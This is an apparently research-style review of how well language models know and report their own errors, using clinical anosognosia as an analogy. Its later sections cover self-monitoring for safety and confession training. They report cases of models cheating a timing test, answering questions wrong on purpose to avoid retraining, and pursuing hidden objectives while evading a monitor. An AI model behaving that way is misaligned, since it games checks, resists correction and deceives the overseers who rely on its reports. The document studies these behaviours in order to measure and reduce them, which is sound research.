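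If a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that it does not report, training might teach the model to report it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) presents a way to train reasoning models to state the confidence that a probe calculates from their hidden states. After training, the probe is no longer needed. But a model could learn to produce similar numbers by recognizing which questions look hard, so better ratings alone would not show that it had learned to use the same hidden-state information as the probe. Researchers would also need to change that information while keeping the question the same, and check whether the stated confidence changes.

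### An imposed impairment

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, did keep the question the same. They studied quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They used several methods to round the weights from 16 bits each to 8 or 4. They tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all with extended reasoning switched off.

Quantization is the closest analogue of a brain lesion among the experiments on models described so far. An ordinary reasoning error is a poor analogue because a model that multiplies badly may never have multiplied well. Quantization changes a working model at a known time and by a known amount, and the intact version is still available for comparison. Clinicians rarely have detailed test results from before an injury, and they can't give the same patient several different injuries.

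The researchers asked each model whether anything had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and how many bits they used, with 240 versions of each question. The 8-bit models answered much like the original models. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but the results varied too much between rounding methods to show consistent awareness. Showing the models an example of their own writing before asking, a rough counterpart of LM's video, did not consistently help.

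The text itself contained almost no trace of quantization. The original model read answers by all three versions, and a probe trained on its hidden states identified which version had written each one just under 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. But a probe on the quantized models' own hidden states identified the version almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards.

Izawa and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights, shared by all three versions of a model, to answer the question about bits. Because the prompts were identical for all three, answering correctly required using differences in the hidden states. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps. When they repeated the training with three identical copies of the original model, accuracy stayed at chance, as expected.

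The trained models failed on other rounding methods, reporting 16 bits for every 8-bit version made by a method they had not seen. Accuracy also dropped sharply when only the number of weights rounded as a group changed. Training on two methods did not solve the problem. The models had learned to label particular patterns correctly, not to recognize quantization in general. By analogy, a model trained to report arithmetic errors might catch the kinds in its training examples and miss others.

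One weakness of the comparison with anosognosia is that many of the quantized models had hardly any deficit to detect. Anosognosia requires a deficit, so a patient who is unaware of a lesion that causes no symptoms does not have it. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average scores of three of the four 8-bit models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The questions also concerned the cause of a deficit, not the deficit itself. A patient can know that her arm doesn't move without knowing which artery was blocked. Likewise, the nearly perfect probe shows that rounding leaves a distinctive pattern in the hidden states, but not that this pattern represents any loss of ability. Researchers could test for awareness of the deficit more directly by asking a badly impaired version, such as the 4-bit Qwen3-32B that lost 43 points on one of the tests, to predict its score. They could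 then compare that prediction with its actual score and with the original model's prediction. If the impaired model predicted the original's score, the resemblance to anosognosia would be much closer.

### Defects that agents describe but do not report

Fukui (2026) argues in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* that teams of AI agents can show something like anosodiaphoria. Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a contract and a technical specification. Each contradiction was between two distant sections. In the contract, for example, one section capped a payment at 200% and another removed the cap for data breaches. Either a single agent reviewed the whole document, or five agents reviewed separate parts and their work was combined into one report.

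The study covered ten model configurations from six developers. Nine of them missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when working alone and 74% to 100% when working in teams. This is mostly to be expected when no agent is responsible for both halves of a contradiction, so in most cases the agents may have had no information about it.

The argument for indifference comes from the agents' private notes, which Fukui collected at two points in each run. In one review, a team used Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning. One agent wrote that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath" and listed the sections that together favoured one party. In its final report, the team flagged none of the four planted contradictions and called the contract "a beautiful artifact, in a grim way". The agents spent much of their attention on whether they had been fair to an absent colleague.

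Fukui concludes that the model noticed the defect but did not treat it as something to report. This fits anosodiaphoria (indifference to a known deficit) better than anosognosia (unawareness of a deficit), because the notes describe the problem. Fukui also rejects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an explanation, since there was no user whose opinion the agents were protecting. The same model found about three-quarters of the contradictions when it worked alone, so it was evidently able to recognize and report them.

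However, the notes may not describe the planted defects. The agent noticed that the contract was one-sided, but a contract can favour one side in every clause without contradicting itself. If the agent missed the contradictions, that is enough to explain why it did not report them. The results across all runs are consistent with this explanation. Teams using this model flagged about 26% of the planted contradictions and made false reports on about 9% of the checks in clean documents, a d′ of only 0.66.

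The information could also have been lost between the agents. A single patient both perceives and reports, but here one agent's private note was separate from the team's report. An agent might have recognized a problem but considered it outside its assignment, or expected another agent to raise it. Such a coordination failure would be closer to information not reaching the report than to indifference.

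The agents' behaviour is harder to interpret because they received, by mistake, section assignments written for a different kind of document. Fukui corrected the assignments and repeated the test on two documents with the same model, without extended reasoning. Detection still fell from 87.5% for a single agent to 15% for a team. The repeat test confirms the effect of dividing the work but does not test whether agents had recognized the defects they failed to report. Fukui also cut reports off at 8,000 characters before scoring them, so a warning near the end of a long report would have counted as a miss.

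Nobody knows how common the behaviour is. Fukui used a language model to flag reports that gave false reassurance about a missed defect, but only 17% to 50% of the flagged reports were real cases, depending on the prompt. Searching for phrases such as "no issues" did not work either, because agents also used them in ordinary agreement. Fukui therefore gives no rate and presents the transcripts as evidence that the behaviour exists.

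To test for indifference, a researcher could have one agent review the whole document and write the report itself. The researcher would then copy the conversation as it stood just before the report and ask the copy whether two specific clauses conflict and whether the client needs to know. The researcher would ask the same questions about pairs of clauses that don't conflict, to check that the agent doesn't just say yes. If the copy answers yes to both questions only for real conflicts, but the original report approves the contract, indifference becomes a plausible explanation. Even then, the first question might have led the copy to notice the conflict for the first time. The evidence would be strongest if the agent had already described the specific contradiction in its own notes, without anyone pointing to the clauses.

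## Combining the measures into one test battery

The tests described so far can give conflicting results for the same model. A model might overestimate its general success rate, give useful confidence ratings for single answers, and still leave its errors uncorrected until someone asks it to check. Clinicians have the same difficulty with patients, so many use several methods.

### How well clinical measures agree

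Prigatano and Sherer describe four ways of measuring awareness after a head injury. A clinician can compare the patient's ratings with someone else's, conduct a structured interview, compare the patient's self-estimate with a test score, or count the errors the patient fails to notice during a task.

Even two questionnaires of the first kind agree only moderately. When patients rated themselves on both the Patient Competency Rating Scale and the Awareness Questionnaire, the two totals correlated at 0.50, so one total accounted for a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.62 for relatives' ratings and 0.69 for clinicians'. The totals may differ partly because raters judge present ability on the first scale and change since the injury on the second.

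Offline and online scores can be uncorrelated. *Neuropsychology of posteromedial parietal cortex and conversion factors* (Ilardi, Chieffi and colleagues, 2021) cites dementia studies in which the gap between patients' and carers' ratings did not correlate with the gap between patients' estimated and actual test scores. In one, people predicted how many words they would remember from each of three ten-word lists. Healthy people adjusted their predictions and were nearly right by the third list, but patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment kept overestimating. The patients also didn't change their ratings of their everyday memory after the test.

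*Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods in 27 patients. The two offline measures, clinicians' ratings and a patient-carer questionnaire, correlated at 0.61. Five online scores, calculated by subtracting patients' results on a test from their own ratings of how they had done, correlated with the questionnaire at 0.20 to 0.59, and only the highest was statistically significant. With so few patients and a strict threshold, a correlation had to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so some of the weaker ones may be real. An earlier study of 92 patients by Hannesdottir and Morris found the same pattern, in which the two offline measures correlated only with each other.

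The one significant correlation between online and offline scores, which involved a short test of planning and self-control, may reflect how well patients did on the test rather than their awareness. Patients who did badly tended to have higher unawareness scores on both measures. When the published correlations are used to hold test performance constant, the correlation falls from 0.59 to about −0.06. Researchers who compare awareness scores across language models need to adjust for accuracy in the same way.

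Tondelli and colleagues nevertheless argue for a single underlying mechanism, because higher unawareness on all three methods was associated with shrinkage in the same part of the brain, the medial temporal lobe. Several of those associations did not pass the stricter statistical test, but weakly correlated scores can share a cause. Even if they do, one score can't substitute for another. Sigala and colleagues also recommend using several methods for brain injuries and applying them separately to each domain.

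Few clinical instruments measure more than one kind of awareness. *Interrater Reliability of the Occupational Therapy Anticipatory Awareness Test* cites a review in which only one of nine assessments measured both emergent and anticipatory awareness. Another review, summarized by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), found 39 instruments, most of which needed further research on their quality.

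### The structured interview

The Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview takes 20 to 30 minutes. The clinician starts by asking whether the patient is different from before the accident, and follows up with prompts. The clinician then rates the patient from 0 to 3 on each of three areas: knowledge of the impairments, understanding of their consequences, and ability to set realistic goals. Higher scores mean less awareness, and the maximum total is 9.

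*Concordance Between the Awareness Questionnaire and Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2019) compared the two measures in 80 people with head injuries. The scores correlated at 0.65. With suitable cutoffs, the measures agreed in 80% to 84% of cases on whether a person was unaware of their deficits.

The 84% agreement is less impressive than the 80%, because chance could account for more of it. At the cutoffs that gave 80%, the interview classed 45% of people as unaware and the questionnaire 48%, so two unrelated measures would have agreed about half the time. At the cutoffs that gave 84%, the shares were 13% and 26%, and unrelated measures would have agreed 68% of the time because each method classed most people as aware. When the methods disagreed, nobody could determine which was right because, as Ownsworth and colleagues note, there is no gold standard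 for measuring awareness.

A similar interview with a language model could cover the same three areas.

| Area | Question for the model | Answer that scores 0 | Answer that scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairments | Which kinds of multi-step problem do you get wrong, and how often? | It names the kinds it fails and gives roughly the right rates | It names none, or only kinds it solves reliably |
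| Consequences | What would happen if a shop used your totals without checking them? | It estimates about how many would be wrong, and why | It expects no wrong totals |
| Goals | Which of these ten problems would you do alone, and which with a calculator? | It asks for the calculator mainly on problems it fails without one | It would do all ten alone, although it fails many of them |

A percentage shows only how far a model's claim is from its results, while an interview can show which weaknesses the model fails to mention. The person scoring the interview would need the model's test results, much as a clinician uses information from a patient's relatives. A general remark such as "I can make mistakes" should score no better than 2, because it is true of every model. To check whether the answers are more specific than that, a researcher could give a rater unlabelled interviews from several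 models and ask the rater to match each one to a set of test results. If the rater does no better than chance, the interviews aren't measuring knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses.

### The battery

Some existing test batteries for models include part of this set of measures. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 524 items in six domains. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. For one set of items, the model also chose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 453 questions on which a model reports its confidence after answering, and the score doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

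In Cacioli's results, models that were better at withdrawing wrong answers were not clearly more or less likely to answer directly (correlation 0.17, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.57). This is only weak evidence that judgments before and after an answer are separate abilities, because the interval is wide and the rate of answering directly measures how cautious a model is more than whether it is cautious about the right questions.

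A battery for reasoning failures also has to record what happens during a solution. The one proposed here uses the same problems for every measure, so differences between scores can't come from differences between problems. It needs about 200 new problems of one kind, with answer keys, hard enough that the model fails at least a quarter of them.

1. After the interview, the model reads a description of the problems and estimates what percentage it will solve.
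2. It forecasts its chance of success on each problem, with no room to work out the answer.
3. It solves each problem in numbered steps. The instructions allow it to flag and correct any step it doubts, but don't require it to.
4. It states its confidence in each final answer.
5. The researcher asks whether the solution contains an error, leaving it in the model's own turn.
6. In a new conversation, the researcher presents the same solution in a user's message as another model's work and asks the same question.
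7. With its solutions in its context but no feedback on them, the model estimates its success rate on new problems of the same kind.

Ten conversations of 20 problems each would keep the text manageable and provide ten opening and ten closing estimates to average. The researcher should collect the forecasts, confidence ratings and reviews in copies of the conversation. Otherwise one measurement could affect the next. For instance, a model that had forecast 60% might repeat that number after solving the problem.

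Steps 5 and 6 change both the solution's position and its stated author. If the results differ, the researcher can test the other combinations to find out which change mattered.

The battery also needs controls. The tested model has to review its correct solutions as well as its failures, so that the researcher can count false alarms. Another model of similar accuracy should forecast the tested model's success on each problem. Moran and Whiting found that one model's forecasts can fit another model's results about as well as they fit its own, so the tested model's forecasts are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than the other model's.

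The third control is a grader of known accuracy. An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but a grader still has to find the first wrong step and decide which remarks count as flags. The grader should not know whom a solution is attributed to or how the model judged it, and should first be tested on solutions with known errors. Small grading errors can distort the results. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems correctly, catches 60% of its failures on review, and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct solutions. If the grader mislabelled 5% of the failures as correct and 5% of the correct solutions as failures, the model would appear to catch only 54% of its failures.

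### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A model predicts it will solve 85% of 200 problems, then solves 140 and fails 60. It flags an error in 9 of the failures and in 7 of the correct solutions. When it reviews the solutions as its own, it catches 24 of the failures. When it reviews them as another model's, it catches 36, including 20 of those 24. It wrongly rejects 7 correct solutions in each review. At the end, it predicts it would solve 84% of a new set.

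The results need uncertainty intervals because another 200 problems would give somewhat different figures. For a proportion *p* of *n* items, an approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a success rate of 70% plus or minus about 6 points. The table uses the Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small numbers, and related methods for differences. The AUROCs are invented too. The last interval assumes a standard deviation of 3 points among the ten opening claims and among the ten closing claims.

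| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 140 / 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
| Discrepancy score | 85 − 70 | +15 points | +9 to +22 |
| AUROC of its own forecasts | – | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.74 |
| AUROC of the other model's forecasts | – | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.73 |
| Failures flagged | 9 / 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Correct solutions flagged | 7 / 140 | 5% | 2% to 10% |
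| Difference in flagging | 15 − 5 | 10 points | 2 to 21 |
| AUROC of confidence afterwards | – | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| Failures caught as its own | 24 / 60 | 40% | 29% to 53% |
| Failures caught as another's | 36 / 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| Difference between reviews | (16 − 4) / 60 | 20 points | 6 to 34 |
| Change in general claim | 84 − 85 | −1 point | −4 to +2 |

The model fails twice as often as its opening claim implies. Its forecasts have some value, but the other model's are just as good, so its forecasts probably reflect how hard the problems look rather than anything the model knows about itself. Its confidence ratings after solving the problems are somewhat better than its forecasts.

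The model hardly changed its general claim, even though all 60 failures were in its context. This isn't good evidence that it failed to update, because it had flagged only 16 solutions. If it counted only those as failures, its expected success rate would be 92%, and it would have little reason to lower its claim. To test updating, the researcher would have to tell the model which answers were wrong and ask again.

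The model flagged failures more often than correct solutions (d′ of about 0.6), but the difference was only just reliable. The seven flagged correct solutions also need checking, because any that contained an error the model noticed and repaired would show good error awareness. If five of them did, the model would have flagged 14 of 65 solutions with errors (22%) and 2 of 135 without (1.5%). Here, we assume that the grader found no errors in any of the seven.

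The reviews show that the model could detect many more errors than it flagged. It caught 9 failures when checking was optional and 24 when asked to check its own work. It caught 36 when the solutions were attributed to another model and moved to a user's message. The model rejected only 7 correct solutions in each review, so it told failures from correct work better in the second, and d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.9. If it had rejected 21 correct solutions in the second review, d′ would have been 1.3, and the extra catches would have come from a stricter standard for accepting solutions.

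The width of the interval depends on how many failures the model caught in only one of the two reviews. Of the 60 failures in both reviews, it caught 16 only when they were presented as another's work and 4 only when they were presented as its own. If it had caught fewer of the same failures in both reviews, the same 20-point difference would have been less certain. If it had caught none of the same failures, the interval would have run from −5 to +45 points.

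The model missed the same twenty failures in both reviews, so its answers give no sign that it registered those errors, though a probe of its hidden states might still find one. For many of the other failures, the model mentions the error when asked about it but doesn't bring it up otherwise. A single total for the battery would hide this pattern, because a model with accurate claims and poor reviews could get the same total.

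### Repeatability, wording and domain

A useful score should be similar when a researcher repeats the test. Simmond and Fleming, in *Reliability of the self-awareness of deficits interview*, interviewed 20 patients twice, two to four weeks apart, and found a reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Cacioli gave each item to each model only once. Comparing half of the domains with the other half gave a reliability of 0.68, but low agreement could also mean that awareness differs between domains.

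Scores based on a few errors are especially unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was higher for wrong answers than for right ones by 8 percentage points in the learning domain and by 93 points in the executive functions domain. Cacioli treats this difference as the most dramatic case of a model's profile changing between domains. But Sonnet answered 97.7% of the 88 executive items correctly, so it got only two wrong. If it had kept one of those two answers, the 93-point gap would have fallen by 50 points.

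Even with the 60 failures in the invented example, the intervals are around 20 points wide, and halving that width would take about four times as many failures. A researcher should also repeat the battery on the same problems to measure the model's random variation, and on new problems to include variation between problems as well.

The wording and format of the questions can also change the results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), confidence in words, confidence as a number and token probabilities measure different things. *Before You Interpret the Profile* screened the answers of Cacioli's 20 models for patterns that would make them uninterpretable, such as keeping nearly every wrong answer. Four models failed the screening, and 12 of the 20 received inconsistent verdicts when the questions were asked before and after answering. However, the screening catches only extreme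 patterns. A simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed, even though its choices contained no information about which answers were right.

Cutoffs chosen in one setting may not suit another. Researchers had proposed a cutoff of 20 points on the Awareness Questionnaire for hospital inpatients, based on whether the patients later found work. For people living at home, Ownsworth and colleagues found that a cutoff of 4 points matched the interview well. Small shifts in a cutoff can also matter, since moving Cacioli's cutoffs by 5 percentage points would reclassify 9 or 10 of the 20 models. Reporting the scores themselves avoids these problems.

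Awareness can also differ between domains, as *Clinical Correlates of Awareness for Balance, Function, and Memory* found in people with dementia. The battery should therefore cover at least two domains and use two wordings in each.

### Memorized problems and training to the test

If a model saw some of the problems and answers during training, it may solve those problems easily and report high confidence in its answers. Its forecasts and ratings would then separate right answers from wrong ones because it recognized familiar problems, not because it could judge its reasoning. It could also reject a faulty solution by comparing the final answer with one it remembered. New problems are the best protection. A researcher who has to use published problems can change the numbers and compare results on the two versions to see how much the scores depend on memory.

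Developers can also improve a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after the fact, can reduce its calibration error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* argues that this cannot count as a metacognitive change, because the model stays the same. In the battery, temperature scaling could remove the average overconfidence in the ratings but would not make the model flag or catch more errors.

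A model trained to predict its own accuracy might instead learn to predict something else that usually goes with accuracy. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tests one possibility by checking whether the model's confidence after training correlates more strongly with accuracy or with how consistently it gives the same answer. The difference matters when a model makes the same error every time. If it always computes 17 × 4 as 58, confidence based on consistency will be high even though the answer is wrong.

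The battery should include domains, error types and question formats that the developer did not use in training. If training rewarded the model for flagging errors, the battery should also check how often it flags correct reasoning.

### Predicting behaviour in real use

A repeatable score may still be useless if it doesn't predict anything outside the test. In dementia research, some awareness scores do predict later events. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, a systematic review, describes six studies in which awareness was associated with whether people with mild impairment later developed dementia. In one, the odds of developing Alzheimer's disease within five years were 2.7 times as high for each additional unit of unawareness. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, the figure fell to 1.6, so those differences explained part of the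 association.

Online measures have less evidence behind them. Prigatano and Sherer report that few studies have examined how error-noticing and self-prediction relate to the broader unawareness that affects treatment and its results.

Researchers must also show that a score adds something to simpler information. *Incremental Utility of Awareness of Deficit as a Predictor of Dementia Outcomes* (Owe, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) compared awareness scores with self-ratings of memory in 793 older people. The awareness score was the difference between a person's self-rating and their result on a memory test, so any advantage over the self-rating could come from the memory test alone. A model's discrepancy score has the same weakness because it includes the model's accuracy.

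For models, a researcher could run the battery on several systems and record how many of their errors reach users uncorrected in ordinary work, such as writing software. The researcher could then test whether the flagging and review scores predict that number better than accuracy alone does. With 20 models, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. It may be easier to compare many tasks within one model and test whether it lets fewer errors through in the domains where its scores are better.

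### Objections to the clinical comparison

A language model has no lesion and usually no healthy baseline, but none of the battery's scores requires a record of an earlier, better state. These differences do rule out a direct counterpart of the Awareness Questionnaire, which asks about change since an injury. Where a baseline is important, researchers can create one by impairing a working model, as Izawa and colleagues did with quantization.

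A bigger problem is that models have no healthy comparison group. Healthy people also overestimate themselves and miss errors, and clinicians judge a patient partly by how far they depart from that norm. No group of models is as obvious a choice for the norm. Testing other models of similar accuracy can show whether a result is unusual, and testing people on the same problems can show how it compares with human performance, but neither establishes how much error awareness a model should have.

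A sceptic might also say that a model's self-descriptions are imitated text. *Before You Interpret the Profile* accepts a version of this objection, that a model's choices to keep or withdraw answers are trained policies rather than introspection, but argues that the test only requires those choices to carry information about which answers are right.

The reply works well for most of the battery. A model could not work out which 60 of 200 new problems it had failed by imitating typical remarks about AI, so if its flags and ratings pick out those failures, they carry information wherever the wording came from. The reply works less well for general claims. A model could state its success rate correctly because its training data included a published test result, in which case the claim would not show that the model had monitored anything.

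Calibration research already provides some of these measures, which weakens the case for borrowing from neurology. Psychology and machine learning have long used item forecasts, confidence ratings, AUROC and d′, and researchers could use them without mentioning anosognosia. Liu and colleagues describe several such measures for models and note limitations, including restricted task formats and sensitivity to how researchers ask for confidence. The clinical comparison does not remove these limitations.

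The comparison is most useful for questions that a confidence rating after each answer can't answer, such as whether a model reports errors unprompted and whether it judges its own work as it would another's. The battery includes the optional flags, the paired reviews and the final claim because of questions like these. Without them, the results would have shown only that the invented model was somewhat overconfident and had an AUROC of 0.72.

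We can't predict from the comparison with patients how the scores will relate in models. The weak correlations come from patients with injured or diseased brains, and the instruments used to test them have problems too. Some of the same measures might be strongly correlated in models, in which case a shorter battery would be enough.

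## What the tests imply for self-monitoring as a safety mechanism

A company might let an AI agent pay its invoices on the condition that the agent hands difficult ones to a clerk, stops if it makes a mistake, and reports any wrong payments at the end of the day. This is self-monitoring, which means using a model's own judgment of its work to decide whether to continue, stop, revise or report. Each condition depends on a different kind of awareness, and a model can have one without the others.

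### Which awareness each use needs

| Safety use | Awareness it needs | Test that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Anticipatory: telling in advance which tasks will fail | Forecasts for single problems, before any attempt |
| Stopping midway | Online: detecting an error before acting on it | Unprompted flags during a solution, with their delay and false alarms |
| Reporting incidents | Retrospective: recognizing an error in finished work | Reviews of correct and faulty solutions, with no hint about which is which |
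| Stating limits of use | Offline: accurate general knowledge of one's abilities | General claims compared with measured success in each domain |

Suppose the agent receives an invoice for 17 boxes at $4 each, calculates 17 × 4 as 58, and pays $10 too little. It could have declined the invoice only if it had predicted the error before calculating, and stopped the payment only if it had detected the error before sending the money. It can still report the incident if it recognizes the error in its records afterwards. It can state its limits without recognizing this particular error, as long as it gives a realistic failure rate for multiplication.

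A model rating its answer after an attempt can use the finished work as well as the task. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings after an attempt could help a reviewer find wrong answers, but its ratings beforehand were no better than chance and would be useless for deciding which problems to decline.

A good result on a requested review is weak evidence that a model will stop without being asked, because Tsui's models often left errors alone until prompted. A model that reports an error also may not correct it. In *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol told customers about errors far more often than it corrected them.

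Stated limits need the least self-awareness from the model, because its developer can measure and publish its failure rates. These rates help a company decide whether to use the agent for invoices, but knowing that it gets 1% of payments wrong doesn't help anyone find those payments.

### Counting faults and false alarms

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. Its self-monitoring catches 40% of the faulty actions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The invented model in the test battery rejected faulty and sound solutions at these rates when it reviewed them as its own.

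The agent flags 40 faulty actions and 495 sound ones, so only 7.5% of its 535 flags are right, and it misses another 60 faults. The model was equally good at telling faults from sound work in the battery, but 77% of its rejections there were right. The share was higher because 30% of the solutions were wrong, so there were far fewer correct solutions for each wrong one, and fewer chances to reject one by mistake.

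A clerk who spends five minutes on each flag would need about 45 hours to check them all, or 67 minutes for each fault found. If the agent instead stops whenever it flags something, it will stop unnecessarily about 12 times for every useful stop. This is worthwhile only if a fault does more than about 12 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, which may be true for a fault in a large bank transfer but probably not for one in a draft email. The agent would have a 92% chance of stopping at least once over 50 sound actions if its false alarms are independent.

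The company could add an outside check, such as a review by another developer's model, that catches 70% of faults. The number of faults that still go undetected depends on how often the agent and the outside check miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, the outside check will miss 30% of the 60 faults the agent missed, leaving 18. If all 30 faults that the outside check misses are among those 60, then 30 remain. The outside check would then catch every fault the agent catches, so self-monitoring would add only false alarms.

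The table assumes that the outside check also flags 5% of sound actions, and that its false alarms are independent of the agent's.

| What counts as a flag | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring alone | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7.5% |
| Outside check alone | 70 | 30 | 495 | 12% |
| Either one, independent misses | 82 | 18 | 965 | 7.8% |
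| Either one, all 30 outside misses shared | 70 | 30 | 965 | 6.8% |
| Both together, independent misses | 28 | 72 | 25 | 53% |

Requiring both flags saves the clerk a lot of work but lets most of the faults through. A company might accept that for small payments but investigate large ones if either flag is raised.

Two language models probably miss more of the same faults than they would if their errors were independent, given how much Moran and Whiting's models agreed about which questions are hard. A developer can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same set of known faults and counting those that both miss. A program that compares each payment with the purchase order may complement the agent better than a more capable language model would, because it fails for different reasons.

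### Training a model to confess

Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to improve retrospective reports by training a model to write them. In the method described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then received a message asking for a "confession". This separate report listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. Another model scored the report for accuracy and completeness. The score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a violation. The researchers applied this procedure 25% of the time during training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

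Using confessions as a safety mechanism depends on honest admissions being easier to write and verify than convincing lies. In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled sentences of other lengths "(12)" and "(18)", which misled the weak model that judged the answers. During training, that judge became worse at spotting wrong word counts. Although the model's confessions had an equally weak judge, they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

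*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of the 12 situations tested, all of which were likely to produce violations. One test asked for code that would run in essentially no time, which is impossible. The model cheated by setting the timer to zero and then explained this in its confession, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. In another test, the model learned that it would be retrained if it got more than half of ten arithmetic questions right. It deliberately answered five wrong and confessed to that too.

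OpenAI reports that, on average, 4.4% of responses contained a violation that the model did not confess. This is a share of all responses, not of violations. If half the responses had contained violations, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of them, but if only a tenth had, it would have failed to confess 44%.

Across five tests for hallucination (stating invented facts), the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of responses, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It admitted a hallucination that had not occurred in 11%, and neither hallucinated nor claimed to have done so in 42.2%. These shares imply that it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but also falsely admitted hallucinating in about 21% of the responses without one. The four published shares add up to only 95.3%. If the missing responses were all unadmitted hallucinations, the 93% would fall to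 84%.

Those tests provoked hallucinations in about two out of five responses. If only 100 of 10,000 ordinary answers contained a hallucination, the same confession rates would produce about 2,140 confessions, of which 93 would be correct. A confession would then be a reason to check an answer, but weak evidence that the answer contained a hallucination.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had committed no violation. When it had, the trained model was more likely to identify the violation as the reason it had failed an instruction, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. Confessions to deliberate underperformance seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong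 answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay under the threshold, which is what an incident report would most need to include for safety purposes.

Almost all the unconfessed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. This seriously limits how well confessions can reveal reasoning failures. In the word-count task, the model had something to confess because it had already noted in its chain of thought that the counts might not be exact. But if an agent calculates 17 × 4 as 58 and nothing in its later computation conflicts with that, it will report that it paid the right amount. Rewarding honest reports does not tell the model that it made a mistake, although asking for a report may prompt it to check again.

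Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that the training made the model more honest. The tests gave it reasons to break the rules but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards, and even the untrained model confessed fairly well. Marks suspects the improvement came mostly from more thorough reports. That would make the result weaker evidence about deception, but for reasoning failures, thoroughness may be more useful than honesty, because a model that rechecks each line of its arithmetic might find an error it had missed.

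### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model trained to admit simple mistakes would also disclose instructions it was supposed to keep secret. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each in two training examples for GPT-4.1, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both examples, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly.

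They tested the model on four long tasks, such as tutoring a user on a new subject. In some runs, its instructions also contained a hidden objective, such as getting the user to receive a suspicious link, and told it not to reveal this. They then asked it to choose between two statements, one of which said that it had hidden goals. The original GPT-4.1 never chose that statement. The trained model almost always chose it when it had a hidden objective, and did so in at most 1% of the runs without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it reported with the share of its reports that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

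The training made the model much better at reporting an incident afterward, but no safer while doing the task. It did not significantly change how often the model achieved its hidden objective or escaped a monitoring model's notice.

The researchers had also trained the model to write the wrong answers itself. When they trained it only to admit wrong answers already in the conversation, most of the benefit disappeared. Marks suggests this is because GPT-4.1 already admitted such mistakes reliably, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers made its later statements about them less honest, and training on admissions could then reverse that. Li and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Training the model to give false answers, without training it to admit them, cut the accuracy of its statements about them from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give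 50%. Marks concludes that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise be dishonest.

Another experiment separated honesty from correctness. The researchers chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version of the model to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, and another version to do the opposite. The first version mostly stopped disclosing hidden objectives, while the second still disclosed them fairly often. The training therefore seems to teach a model to report in line with its own assessment, whether or not that assessment is right. Developers who want a model to report its reasoning failures also have to improve its assessment of its own reasoning.

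Part of the effect may come from the model becoming less obedient to its system instructions. The trained model followed them over a user's conflicting instructions in 61% of cases, down from 72% before training, and it had to disobey its system instructions to disclose its hidden objective. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Their tests also used objectives that the model could read in its instructions, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it had acquired in training.

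### Recognizing harm and causing it anyway

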